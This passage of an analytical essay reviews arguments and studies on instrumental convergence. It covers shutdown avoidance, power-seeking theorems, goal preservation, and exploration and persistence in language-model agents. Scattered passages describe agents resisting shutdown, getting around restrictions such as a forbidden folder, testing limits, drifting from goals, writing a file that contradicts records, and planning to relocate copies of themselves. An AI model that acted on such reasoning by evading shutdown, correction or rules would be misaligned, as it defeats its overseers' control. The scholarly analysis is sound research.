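Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling their agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that ways of counting sheep are all much alike and treat all of Dreamland as it would treat shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but it undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown, which assumes that the number of states determines what agents do.

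A defender could reply that the real world is much bigger than three rooms. An agent that stayed out of Dreamland could build its own sheep-counting network, so the futures outside would include a copy of every future inside, along with many others. Most goals would then favour staying out again. But the same difficulty can arise without Dreamland, because the count depends on how finely we describe the world. Suppose each state included a complete record of the agent's actions, even those that had no effect because the agent was off. Every state could then offer equally many futures, and most reward functions would favour nothing in particular. Restoring the original result means excluding goals that depend on the record, which requires an assumption about what agents want.

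Dreamland works better as an objection to counting than as a safety measure. It would attract an agent only if the agent's goal assigned values to states more or less at random. The coding agent's goal is a high test score by Friday, and Dreamland has no tests to pass. The agent would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid being turned off on Wednesday, and that reason doesn't depend on the number of states.

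### Goals that an agent could easily have had

Finally, Thorstad objects that facts about shuffled goals do not motivate an agent. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut down because it acts on the values it has, even though many shuffled versions of those values would lead it to a different state.

Thorstad doubts that the agent was lucky and that slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other versions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but he does not think a different upbringing could easily have swapped them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffled versions in which he does something terrible, but it hardly makes him more likely to do so. Similarly, a system with a decent capacity to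 learn values and reasonably good training would not get its goals at random.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions of their theorems. But they note that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add only that rewards that avoid the problem may be hard to find.

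*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) offers a better reply by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training. In the video game CoinRun, the agent always found the coin at the end of the level during training, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end, and training could not distinguish between them. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

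Krakovna and Kramar apply this to shutdown. Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation, from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training, and one of its actions now leads to shutdown. Swapping the rewards of states it never visited in training does not change how well a goal fits the training, so every swapped version is still a candidate. If there are n states that the agent could keep revisiting, and it is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the candidate goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the minimum is 3/4, the same share as at the junction.

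This partly answers Thorstad, because goals that fit the training equally well are ones the agent could more easily have had. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce each of these goals, an assumption Thorstad rejects. A person who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't have to be taught separately not to rob old men. If a system extends what it has learned to new cases in the same way, training will never produce most of the goals that Krakovna and Kramar count. They list equal likelihood among their simplifying assumptions, along with the sharp break between training and the new situation, and call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

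The way Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown also matters. Their agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but collects the reward for a room at every step it stays there. With γ = 0.99, a room that it can enter at once and never has to leave is worth about a hundred times its reward. If there are three such rooms and the rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only about once in four million draws. This result depends on their assumption that no reward is negative. If the rewards were between −1 and 0 instead, the agent would collect a negative reward at every step it stayed on, and shutdown would be best almost every time. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem because shutdown in their model gives a reward at every step, so raising or lowering all the rewards by the same amount doesn't change which option is best.

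Turner has become more cautious about what the theorems show. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he thinks the work on retargetability is more likely to apply to realistic agents and training. The earlier theorems still interest him as results about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan, rather than about policies that are optimal for a reward function. On that reading, the theorems would apply to a trained system only if it planned towards internal goals and those goals varied in roughly the way the theorems assume. Tarsney argues that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings can give only limited support to a claim as general as Bostrom's, so he looks for results that need fewer assumptions.

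## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can still predict some of its choices with better than even odds, though fewer than Bostrom expected. Gallow and Tarsney both reach roughly this conclusion using ordinary decision theory, without the assumption in Turner's theorems that the agent collects a reward at every step. Gallow finds three biases in such agents' choices and thinks they give only weak support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney finds that agents do tend to choose power when one option clearly offers more of it. Few real choices are that clear, but an agent within reach of near-absolute power might face one.

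### Drawing desires at random

Gallow starts from the orthogonality thesis, on which an intelligent agent could want anything. He reasons that an observer should therefore treat the agent's desires as a random draw and ask what those desires would lead it to do. In his model, a "world" is a way everything might turn out, and the agent's desires give each world a number, which is higher the more the agent likes that world. Across possible draws, every world has the same average value, values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it, and how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another.

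He counts an action as convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than it would be by chance, which means a probability above 1/n when n actions are available. This test is easy to pass, since with four actions a probability of 26% is enough.

In most of his results, the description of a world includes what the agent itself did. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer a world where it calculated all along to one where it first seized more computers. When worlds are described in this much detail, every available action is the single best one for infinitely many possible desires. No action can be ruled out, so an argument for convergence has to be about how likely an action is.

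When an agent with random desires faces only two actions with fixed consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. For any set of desires that favours the first action, flipping every world's value to the other side of the average gives an equally probable set that favours the second. So an agent with random desires, offered a one-off choice between a fortune and an empty box, is as likely to prefer the box as the fortune.

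### Leaving less to chance

Biases appear when there are at least three actions. Suppose one action leads to a single world for certain, and each of two others has an equal chance of leading to either of its own two worlds. The certain action is worth one random number. Each uncertain action is worth the average of two random numbers, and averages are less often extreme. So the certain action is more likely than either of the others to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the values follow a bell curve, the certain action is best about 37% of the time, and each uncertain action is best about 32% of the time.

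Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding up the squares and taking the square root:

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

An action with a guaranteed outcome scores 1, and one that amounts to a coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71. If the agent's values are drawn from a bell curve, an action is more likely to be the best when its score rises and the alternatives stay the same.

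The effect is limited because in any pair of actions, each is equally likely to be the better one, so no action can be the best of three more than half the time. Gallow also proves that each of n actions has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four.

This bias does not obviously favor the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind does not know what the improved mind will choose, so self-improvement may well leave more to chance than staying as it is. If the agent is novel and disruptive enough, its survival could also leave more to chance.

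### Keeping desires and having more choices

The next bias, toward keeping one's current desires, confirms one of Bostrom's conjectures. Suppose an agent will soon choose between two prizes, a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its current desires, it will choose whichever prize it likes better now. Changing is best only if the agent likes "changed and got a" more than both "unchanged and got a" and "unchanged and got b". If the values it assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, that happens a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

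Whether an agent is likely to keep its desires depends on the decision it faces. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. Its best move is to press left and let its desires change. Gallow expects keeping desires to be the likelier choice in a great many decisions, but he cannot say how many because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

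Agents with random goals also favour actions that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one a day, and each day can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. On the fifth day it has to take the last one. Four of the five possible plans begin with waiting, so an agent that commits to a plan at the start waits on the first day with probability 4/5. An agent that decides afresh each day compares the first prize with the best of the other four and prefers the first only one time in five, so it also waits with probability 4/5. In more complicated decisions, the strength of the bias may differ between the two ways of deciding. The same kind of counting applied at the junction, where shutdown was one of four destinations.

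A bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. The agent can plan to take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or never, which makes eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any of these plans therefore has a ten-in-eleven chance of risking its life in the first round.

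### From a bias to a catastrophe

Bostrom suggested that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow replies that something can make an action more likely without making it likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but is still very unlikely to say 500,000,000. Likewise, a random agent might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to do either.

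It is also unclear whether the biases favour getting rid of people. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them could leave a great deal to chance because it depends on how they respond. People might destroy an agent and so end its future choices, but they also force decisions on one another and on the agent, so a future without them could contain fewer choices. The bias towards keeping desires is more worrying, because an agent that wants to keep its desires may resist being shut down by people who mean to change those desires. But those people may also be useful to it, depending on what it wants.

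Gallow has a good answer to the argument that instrumental rationality alone leads to extinction, but his claim that most of Bostrom's list fails even the weak test is easier to dispute. A reader of an online draft objected that none of his examples contains an action like those on the list, such as developing a technology now in order to do more with it later. Comparing pairs of complete plans doesn't show how likely such a first step is. In the game with five prizes, "take the first prize" and "wait a day, then take the second" are each equally likely to be the better plan, yet waiting is the best first move four times out of five.

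An example shows the effect that adding such an action can have. A dial starts at 0, and an agent has ten days to bring it as close as possible to a target somewhere between −100 and 100. Each day, the agent can move the dial one unit left, one unit right, or not at all. On the first day only, it can instead build a tool that makes every later move ten units long. Without the tool, the agent can only reach positions from −10 to 10. The tool lets it get within 5 units of most targets. If every target is equally likely, building the tool gets the dial closer to the target than not building it 85% of the time.

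But the agent might have no target and instead give every possible ten-day history its own independent value. Building the tool is then one of four opening moves that each lead to the same number of histories, so the best history begins with that move only a quarter of the time, as it would by chance.

The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much an agent's desires have in common across similar worlds. Gallow assumes that they have nothing in common, so an agent that loves having the dial at 57 after one series of moves might hate having it there after another. People would rarely assign goals like that. The coding agent with the Friday deadline, for example, gets the same score whichever fault it repairs first. An agent with this sort of goal will often be drawn to useful tools, as the objection says, but its goals are then no longer completely unknown.

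### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney starts from the outcomes of a decision rather than the routes to them. A lottery, in his sense, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. For example, building the test-running tool gives the coding agent a lottery with a 75% chance of a score of 88 and a 25% chance of 76. Every strategy produces a lottery, so in each situation the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from, including any mixtures it can get by choosing at random. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

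He also assumes less than Gallow about how the agent's goals arise. He assumes that swapping the values of any outcomes leaves the goals equally probable, that no range of values is excluded in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. The values need not be independent of one another. He accepts a claim about such random agents only if it holds for every distribution of goals that meets these conditions.

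In a choice between two situations, a ranking by power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Tarsney tests four rankings against these standards:

| Name | When situation X gives more power than situation Y | Strongest result |
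|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others as well | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in Y lies inside X's set, with room to improve on it in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | Strict |

The simplest case is when one option includes everything another offers. If option Y gives an agent outcome A for certain and option X lets it choose between A and B, an agent that prefers B will choose X. An agent that prefers A can get it either way, so it picks between X and Y at random. Leaving aside agents that like A and B equally, if an agent is as likely to prefer A as B, it will choose X three times out of four.

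As an example of interiority, suppose Y gives outcomes A, B and C a probability of one third each. X lets the agent start with those probabilities and move up to three percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers any of these outcomes to another can do better with X, so it will certainly choose X. It will also accept some risk to get X. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, Y is worth 0.5 and X is worth 0.53, so it would accept a risk of up to about 5.7% of ending up with the worst outcome.

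The permuted versions capture the idea that power should not depend on which particular outcomes an agent controls. They rank more situations, but a higher rank guarantees less about what an agent will choose. In Tarsney's counterexample to strict convergence, Y gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. X offers a choice between two lotteries. The first gives A 1/3 and B 1/2, the second gives A 1/6 and B 2/3, and both give C 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns Y's lottery into the first lottery in X, so X ranks higher because it also offers the second. But an agent that prefers A to B will choose Y, and one that prefers B to A will choose X, so each choice is equally likely. The second lottery doesn't make X a more likely choice, because it is useful only to agents that would have chosen X anyway.

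This problem goes away if the starting lottery is interior, meaning that every outcome has some probability, because the agent can then shift probability in any direction. Suppose Y now gives A 60% and the other outcomes 20% each. X starts with 60% for B and 20% for each of the others, and again allows small changes. An agent that cares only about A still chooses Y. But one that likes A and B almost equally, and dislikes C, chooses X because it can move some probability away from C. Agents like this make X the more likely choice overall.

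Gallow warns that a definition of power can make it trivial that power is useful. Power would be useful if it required no sacrifice, he writes, but so would birthday candles that required none, and nobody expects robots to hoard those. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but thinks they are still informative, because they show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks for power and because they cover several more specific goals. For example, money, energy or computing power might help with any goal, which is roughly what interiority requires. A dead agent has only one lottery left, so if a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power as death. Free information also never reduces an agent's options.

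The argument about survival also shows why Tarsney and Gallow reach different results. Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same lottery over outcomes. In Gallow's detailed worlds they lead to different lotteries, and an agent might care which it gets. Two actions then never lead to the same world, so no action's lotteries can include another's. Only permuted comparisons, which relabel outcomes, remain possible, and Gallow's bias towards having more choices is an example. If we relabel the first prize as the second, "take the first prize" becomes one of the options still open to an agent that waits.

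### Two agents that no ranking fits

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is possible that none of the four rankings applies. A measure that gave every situation a number would rank them all, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent when there are three or more outcomes.

Suppose the agent must choose between two kinds of control over outcomes A, B and C. It can remove one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/2, or boost one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving each of the others with probability 1/5.

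An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 will remove the third. It is then certain to get an outcome it likes, so its expected utility is 1. Boosting one of the outcomes it likes would give it only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that likes only one of the outcomes will prefer boosting, because boosting gives it 3/5 and removal only 1/2.

| | Removal | Boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes two of the three | 1 | 4/5 |
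| Agent that likes one of the three | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Tarsney's assumptions don't determine which kind of agent is more common. A distribution can treat A, B and C exactly alike and still consist almost entirely of agents that like two outcomes, or almost entirely of agents that like one. A ranking that puts removal first will be wrong about most agents if nearly all of them like one outcome, and a ranking that puts boosting first will be wrong about most agents if nearly all of them like two. Ranking them equally doesn't help, because agents would then have to be equally likely to choose either.

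Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete measure, which averages the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes. With the empty set and the set of all three outcomes included, removal scores 0.69 and boosting 0.65, but a population of agents that like only one outcome will not choose according to this ranking.

More information about the agent's goals would settle which option is better for it. Suppose it values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at m. Removal is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting is worth (3 + m)/5, so removal is better whenever m is greater than 1/3. If the agent's values were independent and uniform, as they were at the junction, removal would be better two times out of three. But that prediction would depend on the assumption of uniform values as well as on the idea of power.

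### When near-absolute power is within reach

The gap in the rankings matters less at the highest levels of power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can also bring about any lottery over outcomes, so it can't expect to do better in any other situation, whatever its goals. Perfect control is probably impossible, but an agent's expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

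Suppose the agent that likes one outcome can either expect 3/5 from boosting or try for a position in which it could bring about any outcome it chose with 99% probability. If failure would leave it with nothing, trying is worth more than boosting as long as the chance of failure is below about 39%. The agent that likes two outcomes can already get everything it wants by removing the third, so it has no reason to take even a tiny risk. Tarsney makes the same exceptions in general terms, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or they stand to lose a great deal by seeking it.

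His result therefore predicts more about a system with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about one in a crowded world much like today's. In such a world, even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet private life. He adds that the exact odds matter little for some purposes, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying enough.

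Some agents might also object to power-seeking itself, whatever it would achieve. Tarsney accepts that this would rule out absolute convergence, because a strong enough aversion can outweigh any advantage. He thinks weaker kinds of convergence might still hold, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it. Developers who deliberately train an aversion into a system do have more reason to expect one. Tarsney also does not argue that the goals of real systems will be close to random.

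### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow's analysis supports keeping the same goals more strongly than anything else on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* defines people as instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. This standard does not specify which ends to have, so an agent violates it only by failing to take the necessary means to a goal it has.

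Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a piece of cake on Tuesday. They say she made no instrumental mistake on either day. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal, so at most she failed at a goal she used to have.

A critic replies with a simplified version of another example from Southan and colleagues. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she will never finish the wall. The critic says she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and must press the button to get one. Southan and colleagues answer that an agent can rationally set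 itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

Southan and colleagues disagree with Gallow less than they appear to. Gallow claims only that random agents will keep their desires more often than not in many decisions. He does not think rationality always requires agents to keep their desires, since a third of the random agents rationally change theirs in the decision between prizes a and b. Southan and colleagues do not predict that agents will abandon their goals. They allow that a superintelligence might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, for instance because it cares about them as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder.

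Gallow disagrees with Southan and colleagues about an agent that most wants to keep its desires and get b, but adopts desires that will make it choose a. Gallow judges the change by what the agent wants when it makes the decision, so he concludes that the agent has chosen the worse option. Southan and colleagues think it has broken no rule of instrumental rationality. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they also reject Bostrom's claim that rational agents will tend to keep their goals because doing so makes them better at achieving those goals.

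Gallow and the critic have the stronger argument about an agent that maximises expected utility over future outcomes. On Monday the coding agent wants a high score on Friday. If it repairs four faults a day but loses interest on Tuesday night, the program will finish with a score of 68 instead of 80. The agent counts that loss when it chooses what to do on Monday, so it has a reason to protect its goal. An agent that judged each day only by the goal it had on that day would not have this reason, and might even prefer to replace that goal with one that was very easy to satisfy.

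## Why would a system explore its surroundings and persist after setbacks?

An agent that keeps its goal until Friday still has to find out how to reach it. Exploring its surroundings and trying another route when the first one fails both help it do so, just as building the test-running tool does. Developers can also build in these habits by rewarding a system for exploring or for finishing what it starts.

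### What a look is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose an agent can make an observation, E, before it chooses an action, a. Then

average over E of [max over a of EU(a | E)] ≥ max over a of EU(a)

The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks before choosing, and the right side is what it can expect if it chooses straight away. Looking can't lower what the agent can expect, because the agent can still do what it would have done anyway. It makes no difference if no possible observation would change the choice. The theorem assumes that looking takes no time or resources and affects nothing else, and that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Tarsney lists information among the ways of gaining power.

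Most observations use up time or other resources. Suppose the coding agent knows two ways to repair a fault, only one of which works, and has time to try only one. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so guessing at random is worth 0.5 on average. The agent could find out which repair works by reading a log file, but the lost time would reduce the payoff by 0.1. Reading the log first is therefore worth 0.9, so the agent reads it. It would skip the log only if it were already more than 90% sure which repair works.

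Now suppose the log is in a folder the staff have told the agent not to open. If the agent's utility depends only on the repair and the lost time, opening the folder is still worth 0.9 and guessing is still worth 0.5. The risk of getting caught matters only if it threatens the repair. For the rule itself to affect the choice, the agent's goal has to take it into account. If breaking the rule lowers utility by 0.5, opening the folder is worth 0.4, and the agent guesses.

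A much weaker aversion is enough if the agent has a permitted alternative that is nearly as good. If it could ask the staff which repair works, with a penalty of 0.15 for asking, that option would be worth 0.85. Any aversion above 0.05 would then make it ask.

By this standard, many language-model agents explore too little. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three simulated worlds without a task and told them to explore for up to 100 steps. They then measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5%.

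Ye and colleagues also gave the explorers' notes to Qwen3-4B before it attempted tasks in the same worlds. Claude's notes raised Qwen's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, but Qwen's own notes lowered it by 2.2. This is consistent with Good, whose agent can ignore useless information, because a small model apparently can't ignore a page of poor notes.

### Exploration as a goal of its own

If a reward lies at the end of a long series of correct moves, an agent that moves at random may never reach it, and training then has nothing to strengthen. Designers can get round this by adding a reward for exploration itself. In a common version, the agent predicts what it will observe next and earns a reward for being wrong:

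total reward = task reward + β × prediction error

The number β sets the weight of the curiosity reward. As a place becomes familiar and predictable, the agent earns less of this reward there, so it moves on. But a screen of random noise never becomes predictable, and it can keep the agent watching indefinitely. Some designers therefore reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions, because its predictions of noise can't improve.

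Empowerment is a different built-in motive. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's next few actions, S′ is what its sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is a way of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is called a channel capacity, a term from communication theory, because actions are treated as a message and later observations as the signal received.

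In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. On the landing with three doors, an agent that looks one step ahead has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, and it has zero bits in shutdown. Random noise doesn't increase empowerment, because the agent doesn't control it.

An agent that maximises empowerment has keeping its options open as its final goal, so predicting this behaviour doesn't require a theorem about instrumental convergence. Controllers that maximise empowerment have balanced a pole on a moving cart without being instructed to, and researchers have also applied the idea to video games and underwater vehicles.

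Autotelic agents go further by inventing goals, choosing among them and practising them. The Minecraft agent Voyager, for example, uses a language model to propose its next task and saves working programs as reusable skills. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is this machine playing?*, a review of such systems, that the designers usually still supply the measure of progress, such as novelty or learning progress, and so decide what makes a goal worth pursuing.

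Ordinary language models receive no curiosity reward while they work. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that they explore only through random sampling. A model draws each word from probabilities that depend on its fixed weights and the preceding text, so chance produces much of the variety in what it tries. Training can still teach it useful habits of investigation.

### Where subgoals come from

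A traditional planning program can work backwards from its goal. Each action has preconditions, and any precondition that doesn't yet hold becomes a subgoal. If the coding agent needs a second processor to run the tests faster, and a password to use that processor, then getting the password becomes a subgoal too.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a system on two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal, such as reaching a door, and the lower level earns reward for getting there. Only the upper level's reward depends on the whole task, so the lower level learns to reach doors whether or not anything useful is behind them.

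A language model can write down its subgoals, and because it rereads them before each later step, they influence what it does next. In Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model with no assigned task wrote that its objective was to build "a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". It chose to study ant colonies, noticed a weakness in algorithms inspired by them, and designed a new one. It then analysed the design mathematically and wrote a program to test it. Because it couldn't run the program, it worked through the code in text and found four bugs. At the end of each stage, it left notes that served as its instructions for the next. The agent loop in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) has a fixed step in which the model reads the user's prompts and feedback but sets its next task itself.

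It is harder to establish whether a plan causes a model's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around grid worlds. The model succeeded in worlds that required subgoals, although irrelevant features that looked like goals influenced its behaviour. Before it began to reason in writing, its internal activity carried information about longer plans, but afterwards the activity mostly carried information about the next move. Altering that activity didn't reliably change what the model did.

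### How training can reward persistence

Suppose each route to finishing a task works with probability 0.3, independently of the others. An agent that gives up after one failure finishes 30% of the time. An agent that tries up to three routes finishes 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. If training rewards only finished tasks, the second agent receives more than twice as much reward on average.

GRPO, a widely used training method, shows how this changes a model. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage:

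advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, both by finding another route after the first failed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, including the choice to look for another route.

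An attempt in which the model stopped and honestly reported that it was blocked gets the same −0.58 as one that wrecked the program. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a first route that failed because of a bug and one that failed because the agent lacked permission. Developers can change this by rewarding honest reports or penalising broken rules when they detect them.

Training can strengthen persistence only if persistence sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts at a task fail, each gets an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing. Ye and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B only on task success reduced the share of its surroundings that it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. In the failed runs of agents trained this way, the rate of repeated actions was 63.4% and the rate of recovery from errors was 0.0%. When training alternated between rewarding finished tasks and rewarding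 exploration, repetition fell to 24.9% and recovery rose to 20.1%.

The recovery figures exclude runs in which an agent recovered and then succeeded, so they understate how often agents recovered. They still show that rewarding success doesn't automatically produce an agent that looks for another way. Repeating an invalid action is a kind of persistence, but it is unlikely to get an agent past a limit. Agents whose training also rewarded exploration were better at changing course, and their average success rate on tasks rose from 73.9% to 77.2%. Developers therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to want this ability, which would also help an agent get around a restriction. These results come from small models in simulated worlds, and the real incidents of 2026 are better evidence about the most capable models.

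### Holding on to a goal

An agent can also keep working while losing track of its original goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents departed from their assigned goal when they met competing goals, or after they had pursued a different goal as a means to the assigned one. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long task and when something in the environment pressured them to change course. This seems to be partly because a model becomes more inclined to continue the patterns in its record of the task as that record grows. A subgoal the agent has pursued for the last hundred steps can then replace the goal it was meant to serve.

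Newer models are better at keeping to the goal they were given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund, told them to maximise its profits, and found that recent ones mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often kept drifting. This matters for any company that passes long jobs from a cheap model to a better one.

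Whether these agents keep to their goal or drift from it seems to depend partly on what is in their record. This doesn't look much like a rational agent protecting its goal because it foresees the consequences of losing it. Better resistance to drift has drawbacks as well as benefits. As *Inherited Goal Drift* notes, one thing that currently limits deceptive agents is that they can't stick to a plan for long.

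### Agents left without a task

If a model has acquired lasting goals in training, they might show when nobody assigns it a task. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In the prompt, he told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted, though he also described them as designed for "continuous exploration". They could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered questions.

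In seven of the eighteen runs, the agents set up projects, as the one studying ants did. In four they ran experiments on their own behaviour, such as trying to predict their next action, and in seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. This consistency suggests that training gave each model its own tendencies, but a tendency to write about consciousness when told it may do anything is much weaker than a goal that would outweigh an instruction.

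No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the agents could do little except write. They also had no demanding goal, and according to the argument for instrumental convergence, agents will gather resources because resources help them achieve their goals.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four simulated public-service offices, including one planning hospital staffing and one monitoring waterways, and filled them with records containing real problems for agents to find. They tested ten models in 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. Three of the four prompts let the agent choose what to do, and the fourth asked for a summary of the files. The researchers later added 600 runs with a vague request of the kind a busy manager might make.

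| Prompt | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as "Do what you want." | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

Exploration took up 84.1% of all turns, but about a third of it was rereading files, which doesn't look like curiosity. Only the agent could change the files, so by Good's reasoning, rereading them had no value unless the model had lost track of their contents. Testing limits accounted for 0.7% of turns, mostly reasoning about software that the agents weren't allowed to load. Agents tested limits less often in the open-ended runs (0.34 turns per run) than in an empty environment (0.87).

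Some of this inaction may have been reasonable, because the agents couldn't ask anyone questions and said they needed an instruction in 32.4% of the open-ended runs. Most of the models were also small or old. The general finding that agents read but don't act doesn't hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude model for the vague request, worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for the nine models in the table. In 35% of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

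Even capable models can explore little when they choose among goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) ran five models 50 times each on a game that 175 people had played. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. People gradually explored different potions, although learning more recipes earned them nothing extra. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly.

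Agents behave very differently when they have more to do and some encouragement. Cloos and colleagues left thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents running for thirty hours each on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents built towers, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and set themselves challenges, such as reaching a height of 30 units, a number with no significance in the simulation. One drew a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. A file in their workspace described them as curious and easily bored, so they were partly following that description. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file, but the detailed evidence comes from the thirteen that had it.

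The exploration proved useful later. When Cloos and colleagues assigned tasks on the island, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of thirteen newcomers. Six agents had also discovered a way to throw blocks much higher, which the designers didn't know their simulator allowed. This discovery was harmless, but it illustrates a problem with setting limits in advance, since people can't forbid a method they don't know exists.

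*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a budget, and running out of money counted as death. The agents wrote essays, composed music and devised a way to move a copy of an agent elsewhere if the others agreed that its host machine had failed. None earned enough to survive, so the researchers began giving each agent 15 dollars a day. One later sold a book of its essays for 5 dollars.

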